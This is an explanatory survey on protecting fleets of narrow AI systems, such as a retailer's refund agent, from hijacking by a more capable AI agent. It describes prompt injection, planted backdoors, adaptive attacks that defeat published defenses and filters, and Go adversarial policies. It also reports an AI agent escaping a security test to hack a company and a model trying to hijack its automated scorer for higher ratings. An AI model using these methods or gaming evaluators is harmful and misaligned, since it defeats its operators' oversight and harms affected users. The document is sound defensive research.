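# Protecting fleets of narrow AI systems from hijacking by a more capable AI agent

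## How a more capable AI agent could take over narrower systems

Companies and governments run many AI systems that each do one limited job, such as answering support mail, reviewing code, approving expenses or sorting images. Such a *narrow system* may be a small specialized model or a large general model that its operator has confined to one task. A *fleet* is a large group of these systems that share models, software, credentials or an operator. *Hijacking* a system means making it serve an outsider's goal against the wishes of its operator or user. Here the outsider is another AI agent, more capable than the systems it attacks and pursuing goals its developers never intended, whereas security work usually assumes a human attacker. This possibility became practical in July 2026, when, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), an OpenAI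 agent escaped a security test and hacked into the AI startup Hugging Face.

Hijacking is different from collusion, in which AI systems cooperate willingly against the people who run them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists covert collusion among the ways that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. A system hijacked by a hostile email was working properly until the email arrived, so it makes sense for defenders to inspect its inputs closely. Inspecting inputs helps much less against collusion, because the problem starts inside the systems.

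### A refund agent and four ways into it

Suppose a retailer uses a language model as a refund agent that reads customers' email, looks up their orders and issues payments. The model itself only produces text. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how an ordinary program, the wrapper, turns that text into actions. The wrapper sends the model its instructions and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool in an agreed format, the wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without naming a tool. The wrapper holds the payment credentials and issues a refund when the model writes a line of text that requests it, so anyone who can control what the model writes can also issue payments.

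The easiest way to take over a narrow system is through what it reads. The refund agent is built to take messages from anyone, so an attacker can put instructions in an email or attachment and hope that the model follows them instead of doing its task. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no password or access to the retailer's network.

The agent could also attack *the model and its supply chain*, which includes the data, weights, code, packages and hosting services that went into the deployed model. Nearly all of these come from third parties, and tampering with any of them can plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The retailer is unlikely to find a backdoor by inspecting the model. As Rescorla points out, a customer cannot read a model's intentions from its weights, and a model may behave well in every test but badly in production.

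*The fine-tuning endpoint* is a service that lets customers train a provider's model further on their own data. The retailer might have used one to teach the model its returns policy. This training changes the model's weights, so an attacker who gets material into the training data, or takes over the retailer's account with the provider, can alter how the agent treats all later mail.

Finally, an attacker can target the *tools and credentials* rather than the model. With a stolen payment key, an attacker can make payments without the agent. An attacker can also falsify order records, so that the agent follows its rules correctly but pays out based on false information. Xu and colleagues treat this manipulation of evidence as a separate weakness from confusion about instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch it, because the false records contain no commands.

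These routes differ in reach as well as in difficulty. A tampered model affects every system built on it, while a hostile email normally affects only the run in which the agent reads it. But if the agent keeps a memory, Xu and colleagues warn, planted text can resurface in later sessions as trusted context.

### Why a language model cannot simply ignore the email's instructions

The retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the order record all reach the model as one sequence of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to this arrangement, in which only textual separators divide inputs that deserve very different degrees of trust. The model can learn to give these separators weight, but because they are also just text, no mechanism forces it to.

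Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In this attack, someone types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models can't be protected this way, because internally they don't separate data from instructions and only predict the next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word). Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking the untrusted parts of its input, can make attacks much rarer, but does not guarantee that the model will never treat data as an instruction.

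David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The refund agent fits this description because it can issue payments and the customer cannot. David C also passes on a design rule from an online exchange between two developers, that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. By that rule, a model that reads mail from strangers should have no privileged tools. The refund agent breaks the rule by design, and a retailer who wants one anyway has to decide which payments a stranger should be able to trigger.

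An image classifier has a different weakness. Suppose the retailer uses one to judge whether customers' photographs show damaged goods. An attacker can construct an image that the classifier labels wrongly, known as an adversarial example, but can't use an image to tell it to issue a payment, because it takes no instructions. Rescorla's illustrations include a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle, and he notes that such inputs often work on models other than the one they were designed to fool. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. If a "damaged" label leads directly to a refund, the attacker can get one without giving instructions to any system.

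### What changes when the attacker is a more capable AI

A human fraudster can already attempt all of this. An AI agent can make far more attempts, adjust each one based on the last, and run many copies of itself that share what they find. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured what happens when such an attacker also becomes more capable. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which a model works through a user's task with simulated tools, and the last tool's output contains the attacker's text. An attack succeeded if the model then made a specific tool call unrelated to the task.

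With 150 tries per scenario, an attacker running on Gemini 3.6 Flash failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 76% of scenarios, while the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34%. With Gemini 4 Argon as the target, the same change of attacker lowered resistance (the share of scenarios in which the attacker failed) from 100% to 87%. Averaged over seven target models, resistance was about 42% against each of the two weakest attackers, 39% against the next and 23% against Argon, so most of the decline came with the last increase in attacker capability.

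These results warrant some caution because the team switched off the defenses that Google places around its Gemini models. The team also chose goals that were mostly harmless in themselves, so that a model could not pass merely by recognizing something dangerous. The attackers got detailed feedback on every try, whereas a stranger writing to a refund agent sees much less, perhaps only whether the money arrives.

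A more capable agent may also be better at ordinary hacking, which matters most for the tools and credentials. Rescorla cites a report from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. People who are good at writing deceptive emails don't usually know how to break into an order database, but a capable agent might do both and choose whichever is easier. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the two skills go together, since Argon was their best attacker and also scored by far the highest on a test of exploiting software flaws, with 87% against 54% for the runner-up, GLM-5.3. The evidence is thin, because they compared only five attackers, and GLM-5.3 did no better against Argon than Kimi K3 did, even though Kimi K3 scored only 32% on the hacking test.

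Limits on what an agent is able to do may still hold against a more capable attacker. However persuasive an email is, it cannot make the refund agent use a credential that the agent does not have. Rescorla recommends assuming that the model is as malicious as it could be, and then asking what its permissions would let it do. If the payment software refuses any refund above $50 and returns money only to the card that paid, both limits hold no matter who wrote the email. But the payment software may have flaws of its own, and a better hacker is more likely to find them. The limits also do not prevent bad decisions within them, so an attacker can still talk the agent into a $40 refund that nobody owes.

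### What a success rate measures

Most of the evidence on hijacking is reported as percentages, but an *attack success rate* can mean either the share of individual attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for a single model, and either would be misleading alone. Individual prompt injection attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could find a successful attack in most of the scenarios.

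The *attack resistance rate* avoids some of the confusion. It is the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded within a stated number of tries. Kurakin and colleagues write it as ARR@*k*, where *k* is the number of tries. Subtracting it from 100% gives the attack success rate per scenario.

The number of tries matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

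1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The chance rises very quickly for weak models. In a small experiment in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters followed the most effective kind of injected instruction about half the time, which implies near-certain success within ten tries.

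Measured success rates often rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within fifteen. If every attempt had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the rate within fifteen would have been about 38%. It was probably lower because the average combines scenarios in which attacks succeed easily with others in which they hardly ever do, and repetition adds little in either case. Success rates rise faster when an attacker learns from its failures, because its later attempts are better than its earlier ones.

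An agent that has resisted every attack so far may still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discusses an email-reading agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He takes this as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against relying on it where the damage would be irreversible. An attack that works once in 2,000 independent tries has about a 5% chance of failing 6,000 times in a row. The attempts were also limited by the skill of the people who made them, so a more capable AI agent might succeed where they failed.

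It also matters whether the test was static or adaptive. A *static* test runs a fixed set of attacks against every system, while in an *adaptive* test the attacker adjusts to the defense. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large gap between the two in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack that testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%. The model is long out of date, but researchers still rely too much on static tests. Wang and colleagues reviewed research up to October 2025 and found that 14 of 37 attack papers already used automated search, while the papers proposing defenses still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

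### Three senses in which a defense may scale

A defense *scales with the attacker's capability* if it protects about as well against a strong attacker as against a weak one. By that standard, Gemini 3.8 Flash's training did poorly in the DeepMind experiment. A cap on refunds should do well if the software enforcing it is sound.

If persistence gains an attacker little, the effort of a hijacking grows with the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model that Kurakin and colleagues tested, withstood the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full budget of 320. Limiting how often one sender can write, or raising an alarm after several failed payment requests, makes each try harder for the attacker, though the model remains as easy to fool.

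A safeguard also scales *with the size of the fleet* if adding systems does not disproportionately increase the damage or the cost of preventing it. Having a clerk approve every payment may work very well for one refund agent but be unaffordable for ten thousand. The larger worry is that systems in a fleet fail together. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on any one system, it would compromise about ten of a thousand unrelated systems. Against a thousand identical ones, it would usually compromise none, but one time in a hundred it would compromise nearly all of them.

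Real fleets lie somewhere between those extremes. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier month-long attack competition, reported that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another, depending on the model. Giving agents different jobs does not protect them much either. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, about a competition the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley, essentially the same deception worked on an agent that approved expenses and on one that reordered industrial supplies.

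The way attacks transfer between models also favors a strong attacker. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published in March 2026, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. An attacker able to beat the best-defended model in a fleet may therefore be able to hijack many of the others with little extra effort. Those others can also be much easier to hijack in the first place. In the figures that Schneier reproduces, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the less capable variants, Terra and Luna. A retailer that saves money by running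 its simplest jobs on the smallest model, but gives that model the same payment key as the rest, makes it the natural first target.

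## What theory says about defending a weaker system against a stronger attacker

A misaligned agent may be very capable and still lack money, private data or access to other organizations' machines. Narrow systems already have some of these because they need them to do their jobs. An agent that hijacks these systems gains powers it would otherwise have to acquire one at a time. It can also pick whichever system is weakest, such as a cheap model that holds the same payment key as its better-defended neighbors.

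### Who has made the argument, and who disputes it

Two surveys of the risks from interacting AI agents contain most of this argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that act for people or organizations as vulnerable extensions of them. An attacker can use such an agent to extract private information or to take actions that the person it represents would not want. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) says more about where an attacking agent's goal might come from. A human may have set the goal, it may have emerged from training or a badly designed reward, or a human may have set a broad aim and left the agent to pursue it. The damage can look the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Closing an account may stop a human fraudster, but a misaligned agent needs changes to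 its training or authority.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also borrow a rule from ordinary network security. When attackers control several machines, defenders assume that one very powerful adversary coordinates them all. In a fleet, each hijacked system may help compromise others, so a defender who considers only the original agent's abilities will underestimate the attack.

A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues suggests that a model may attack another model without being instructed to. They trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it to write movie reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the model believed another language model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and got it to return 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it believed humans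 would score them. The model had learned the technique from the documents, so the result shows only that a model may use such knowledge without being told to. Modern models have probably learned about prompt injection in training anyway.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion from a similar picture of the world. Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a wide range of services, each built for a limited task, and argues that a well-prepared world need not fall to a misaligned superintelligent agent. Very capable services could exist before such an agent does, and people could use them to design defenses and test them in exercises that favor the attacker. The agent would also have plenty of competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that an agent has "superpowers" only if its abilities substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization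 combined. Drexler replies that an agent can be enormously capable by present standards and still lack superpowers if the systems around it are also capable.

This reply assumes that defenders prepare first and that nobody obstructs them. It also counts the world's other AI systems as resources for the defense, but hijacking can move those systems to the attacker's side. Drexler is mainly concerned with physical security and world stability, and a company could lose control of its entire fleet without destabilizing the world.

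A narrow system can still be worth hijacking, because a narrow task often comes with broad access. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments reuse the credentials of a person or a service account, so the agent can do whatever that account can do. An attacker gains little from a system whose operator confines it tightly. An image classifier may hold no credentials at all, and a hijacked tool that summarizes public news can only produce bad summaries. But many agents with restricted access can each leak a fragment of something sensitive, and an attacker can combine the fragments.

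A very capable agent might also find ordinary hacking easier than hijacking. This is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on prompt injection, but a weaker reason to ignore hijacking. Programmers can repair a known software flaw, but nobody has a comparable repair for a model that confuses data with instructions. As operators fix their ordinary software, hijacking will probably become the easier attack. It may also be harder to trace, since a hijacked system acts with valid credentials. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that when agents use human accounts and pass tasks along a chain, investigators may not be able to tell which agent did what.

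### Repeated tries and shared weaknesses

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. An attacker needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of success, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. Training that lowers *p* from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the number of attempts needed from 300 to 3,000. That would discourage a person who writes each email by hand, but it may barely slow down a program.

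Repeated attempts are risky for the attacker too if somebody is watching. Suppose staff notice 5% of attempts and shut the attacker out for good when they do. The attacker is then five times as likely to get caught as to succeed on each attempt, so its chance of ever succeeding is only about one in six, however long it keeps trying. This works only if the attacker can't return under another name, and only for attempts that staff have a chance to see. An attacker can avoid this risk by practicing on its own copy of the same model.

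The checks can be random, and the attacker may know how often they happen. An attacker who knows that clerks check one refund in twenty still doesn't know which one they will check. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues review security games, a branch of game theory in which the defender commits to a randomized plan and the attacker then chooses its best response. Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on this idea. The standard models assume a perfectly rational attacker, so their guarantees don't rely on the attacker making mistakes. However, a clerk who checks the right refund still has to recognize the fraud.

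Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so the formula can be badly wrong over long campaigns. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 99%. A better attacker might have succeeded in the scenarios where this one failed, so the slower rise is not a fixed property of the model.

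For a whole fleet, the relation between the systems' weaknesses matters at least as much as the success rate. The table works out the earlier example of 1,000 systems that each have a 1% chance of falling, and adds a case between the two extremes:

| How the 1,000 systems fail | Average number lost | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 99.996% | 1 in 10^2000 |
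| In ten groups of 100, each group with its own shared weakness | 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| All together, through one shared weakness | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The best arrangement depends on what the systems protect. If each refund agent controls a separate, limited pot of money, the retailer can absorb the loss of ten but perhaps not of a thousand, so it should want their weaknesses to differ. But if every agent holds the same master key, the attacker needs to hijack only one, and a mixture of models raises the chance of a disastrous loss from 1% to near certainty. It therefore makes sense for an operator to separate its systems' credentials before diversifying their models.

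AI systems are often not independent of one another because they have so much in common. Hammond and colleagues point out that the cost of training leading models limits how many developers can build them, so many agents are likely to run on a few similar models and share their vulnerabilities. Models from different developers may also resemble one another, because their training data overlaps or because one model learned from text that another produced. This fits the contests described earlier, in which many attacks carried over from one model to another. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, watching for systems that misbehave together, and introducing updates gradually. A gradual update gives an operator a chance to find a new weakness while most of the fleet still runs the old version.

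An agent's failure rate may also depend on the systems it is connected to. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, an agent with access to customers' records might write a summary for an agent without that access. The summary can include sensitive facts that the second agent is not allowed to see, even if both agents work as intended and nobody attacks them. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the leak, and no calculation from their separate failure rates would include it.

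Several systems can also be safer than one, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a refund needs approval from two models with independent weaknesses, and a single email has to fool both. If each model falls for 1% of attempts, both fall for one attempt in 10,000, and 300 attempts give the attacker only about a 3% chance of success. If the two models are copies with the same weakness, the chance is about 95%, roughly what it would be with a single approval.

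### What filters and inspections cannot guarantee

A common way to protect a model is to put a filter in front of it that rejects hostile input. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this cannot work for every model if the filter runs significantly faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter this fast can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The result holds even if the filter has learned from the model's responses beforehand, but it assumes the filter cannot see the model's internal workings when it decides. The proof also assumes the existence of cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve.

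The attacker in this theorem doesn't need to be especially powerful, since producing the hostile prompts takes about as much computing as producing the innocent ones. The filter fails because it is weaker than the model it protects, as when an operator puts a small classifier in front of a large model. If a narrow system runs on a small model, its operator can use a larger model as the filter, and the theorem does not cover that case.

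Ball and colleagues object that an operator with a filter that capable could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure the filter was trustworthy. They have a fair point about the expense, but the filter needs no payment key, so an attacker who fools it still has to fool the refund agent to get any money.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result about filters that check a model's outputs. Again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, they show that any model has a harmful counterpart, about as fast, whose outputs no efficient filter can tell from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognize, they say, building the filter is trivial. For example, a simple program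 can recognize a refund above $50. An operator can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving a system only actions that simple software can check.

The result about prompts becomes stronger if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret they share. It then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, a class that includes practically any usable program, and it needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. A company could face this situation if it installs a tampered model.

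These theorems all show that troublesome models exist, and Ball and colleagues grant that the ones they construct are contrived. But they cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, a kind of flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. That precedent is a reason to take such results seriously, though many theoretical weaknesses never lead to a theft. The theorems rule out only a general guarantee that a filter will stop every attack, so a filter may still stop most attacks on a real refund agent.

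Inspecting a model before deployment also has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets it, using a secret key, change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can do this to any classifier in a way that the bank cannot detect by submitting applications and looking at the answers, because the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored and honest versions differ.

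In some cases, a defender cannot detect tampering even with access to the weights and training data. For two fairly simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish a tampered classifier from an untampered one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The proof does not cover the methods behind today's language models, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite later work on encrypted backdoors, which they think could let an adversary build hidden abilities into a neural network. Experiments have since planted backdoors in language models, but they cannot rule out detection by tests that nobody has invented yet, as a proof of this kind does.

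Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways for the bank to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could demand proof that the company carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. This would take far more computation than the training alone, and it does not help a bank that also relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train. The bank could train the classifier a little more itself, but some of the backdoors survive this. Or it could add random noise to each application to mask the small changes that activate the backdoor. The bank would need to know roughly how large those changes are, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it.

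*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more promising result, proving that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and without access to the model's code or weights. The techniques are inspired by problems in which the correct answer for one input follows from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. For such a problem, a defender could ask the model about the random inputs and work out the answer it needs without showing the model the input the attacker prepared.

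Whether this works depends on the true answers, which the attacker does not control, so a more capable attacker gains nothing by building a cleverer model. But the true answers need a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to see what that structure would be for photographs of damaged goods, or for most of the jobs that companies give to language models.

### Security rules that do not depend on outwitting the attacker

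Some older ideas in computer security don't depend on recognizing hostile input. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents, apply several of them to AI. They argue from the history of web security that structural changes succeeded where attempts to recognize malicious input had failed, as with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that an attacker has submitted as text. A model reading natural language has no such clean separation between instructions and data, so they want ordinary software around the model to decide which actions it may take.

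James Anderson described the basic device, the *reference monitor*, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It is software that checks every attempted access against a set of rules. As Narisetty and colleagues summarize it, the monitor must run every time, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works. For the refund agent, the monitor could be the payment software that enforces refund limits.

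The monitor enforces its rules whether or not they are good, so the undeserved $40 refund still goes through. It also does not stop harm done only through words, such as a hijacked support agent giving customers a false returns policy. Secrets can leak through events that the rules do not treat as access, such as whether a task finishes or stops with an error. If a language model writes the rules, as in some recent systems for controlling agents, an attacker may be able to influence those rules.

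A monitor also has to be free of exploitable flaws. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes a 1975 warning that no complete method existed for excluding flaws from large general-purpose systems. The situation has improved for small systems. Drexler points to seL4, an operating system kernel whose security guarantees are mathematically provable. A more capable attacker cannot get around a correct proof, but it can look for whatever the proof leaves out. For example, a proof about a kernel does not show that the payment software running on it has sensible rules.

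*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of the warning, also set out the principle of *least privilege*: every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. An attacker who hijacks a system then gains only the access that system needed, which limits the damage even if the hijacking was easy. Applied across a fleet, the principle also removes the shared master key that would let an attacker who hijacks one system get into all the others.

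Least privilege cannot remove dangerous access that a job requires. A refund agent, for example, must be able to trigger refunds. The principle is also harder to follow when the job keeps changing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that agents hand tasks to one another and call on outside tools as they work, while the usual ways of assigning permissions assume human employees with fairly stable roles. An operator who cannot predict what access an agent will need is likely to give it too much.

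In Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of *integrity levels*, every program and every piece of data has a level that reflects how far others can trust it. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. Narisetty and colleagues turn this into a rule for agents, under which a model that has read untrusted text may no longer authorize an important action. The rule that David C passed on, that a model should have only the privileges of whoever supplied its input, leads to much the same result. The refund agent would lose its power to pay as soon as it opened a stranger's email, whether or not the email was hostile.

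Taken literally, the model therefore forbids the service the retailer wants. The usual solution is to have a trusted person approve the action, but an attacker can try to deceive that person too, and a clerk who sees hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this approach is determining which such tasks can be secured. The levels must also be assigned correctly. If an employee pastes a customer's message into a request, the software may treat the customer's words as the employee's own. Biba's rules also protect data only against improper changes, so they would not stop an agent from reading a confidential record and repeating it to a stranger. Preventing that requires separate secrecy rules.

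Least privilege alone does not solve the *confused deputy* problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. The refund agent may need the power to pay any customer, and one customer could get it to use that power on another customer's order. One remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The retailer could take away the agent's general payment key and have other software issue a token with each email, valid for one refund on the sender's own order. If an email then persuaded the agent to refund a different order, the refund would fail because the agent would have no token for that order. However, the software that matches senders to orders would become a target, and no token can establish whether the sender's lamp arrived broken.

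## Experiments on training models to resist hijacking

A payment cap limits what a fooled refund agent can do, but a retailer would also like an agent that is hard to fool, so developers try to train one. Experiments can test whether the training keeps working as attackers improve, and some of the clearest involve programs that take no instructions.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

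A program that plays the board game Go reads a position and returns a move, so nobody can order it to lose, but an opponent may be able to steer it into losing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, and let it query KataGo's neural network but not inspect the weights. Its training took less than 14% of the computing that KataGo's did, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

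The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and leaving the ring open to capture. An earlier attacker had tricked KataGo into ending games too soon, at least when KataGo did not search ahead. A hard-coded rule stopped that trick, so the researchers trained another attacker, which found the ring strategy. This attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

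KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defense, that attacker won 92% of its games. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a completely different trick.

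Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race, repeatedly training an attacker against the current defender and then a defender against that attacker. The final defender beat nearly every attack it had seen, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games against it. According to the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, the new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as much. However, the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games against a defender that searched far more than that.

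One possible explanation was that all these programs used the same type of neural network. The researchers therefore built a program on a different type, a transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page from the project, describes this program as just short of superhuman and still vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from how the programs learn. A program that practices only against itself never faces an opponent that plays strangely, so its practice may never expose its errors.

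These experiments ended in 2024, and later defenses may do better. The experiments showed that a system can be highly skilled at a task without being robust, even in a game where every opponent is trying to win and can only place a stone or pass. Similarly, the retailer's image classifier could be more accurate than any clerk and still approve a photograph that every clerk would reject.

### Teaching a language model whom to obey

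Language models have an extra problem because anyone who can put text in their input can try to give them instructions. Developers respond with *model hardening*, which means training a model to resist hostile instructions. One form trains the model to rank the sources of its text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the *instruction hierarchy*. Each input carries a label for its source, such as the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking source when two conflict. The retailer's rules would then outrank anything in a customer's attachment.

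Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train models to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ puts the two in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model on examples in which the data contain a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that do the user's task over answers that obey the stray instruction.

The developer can train the model on a fixed collection of attacks, or generate new ones during training that target whatever the model still gets wrong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the second kind of *adversarial training* has produced real robustness in image recognition, and only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

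For a while, researchers mostly judged such methods with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It gives an agent an ordinary office task with simulated tools, places a prewritten hostile instruction in one tool's output, and checks whether the agent follows it. AgentDojo therefore measured resistance to a particular set of attacks, most of which had already worked on some model. By the second half of 2025, those attacks had largely stopped working on new frontier models. The models might have become resistant to injection in general, or they might only have learned to recognize familiar attacks.

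### Twelve published defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to tell these apart. They attacked twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods adjusted to each defense. Two of the defenses concern jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to get harmful material out of the model. The success rates below are shares of test cases, except for Data Sentinel.

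| Defense | Approach | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add a protective prompt, found by automated search, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Train on examples of injection | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Train on examples of injection | 96% |
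| Circuit Breakers | Train on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter inputs with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text stops a detector model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

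The rows are not directly comparable, because each defense was given the kind of test its inventors had used. The most informative comparison is within the row for Meta SecAlign, where 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded but an adaptive attack on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time. Training had made the model resistant to the fixed attacks but had done very little to make it resistant to injection in general.

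Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attackers' computing, and they gave some attackers extra information, such as a filter's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether each defense could fail, so their figures do not show how hard each one is to break. A retailer whose attackers are mostly clumsy fraudsters may still benefit from a filter, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters for that purpose. But a capable AI agent with plenty of computing is much closer to the attacker they had in mind.

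On a selection of the tests, they also compared automated search, which found a successful attack in 69% of cases, with more than 500 human contestants, who collectively found one in every case. In October 2025, a large group of people was therefore still a greater threat than a program, but that changed within a year.

### What 464 people could do to 13 models

The contest that CAISI summarized in March 2026 took place around the end of 2025 and tested how well the leading models of that time resisted human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The definition of success was fairly strict. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a specific harmful action and also send its user a reply that gave no hint of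 it.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to find.

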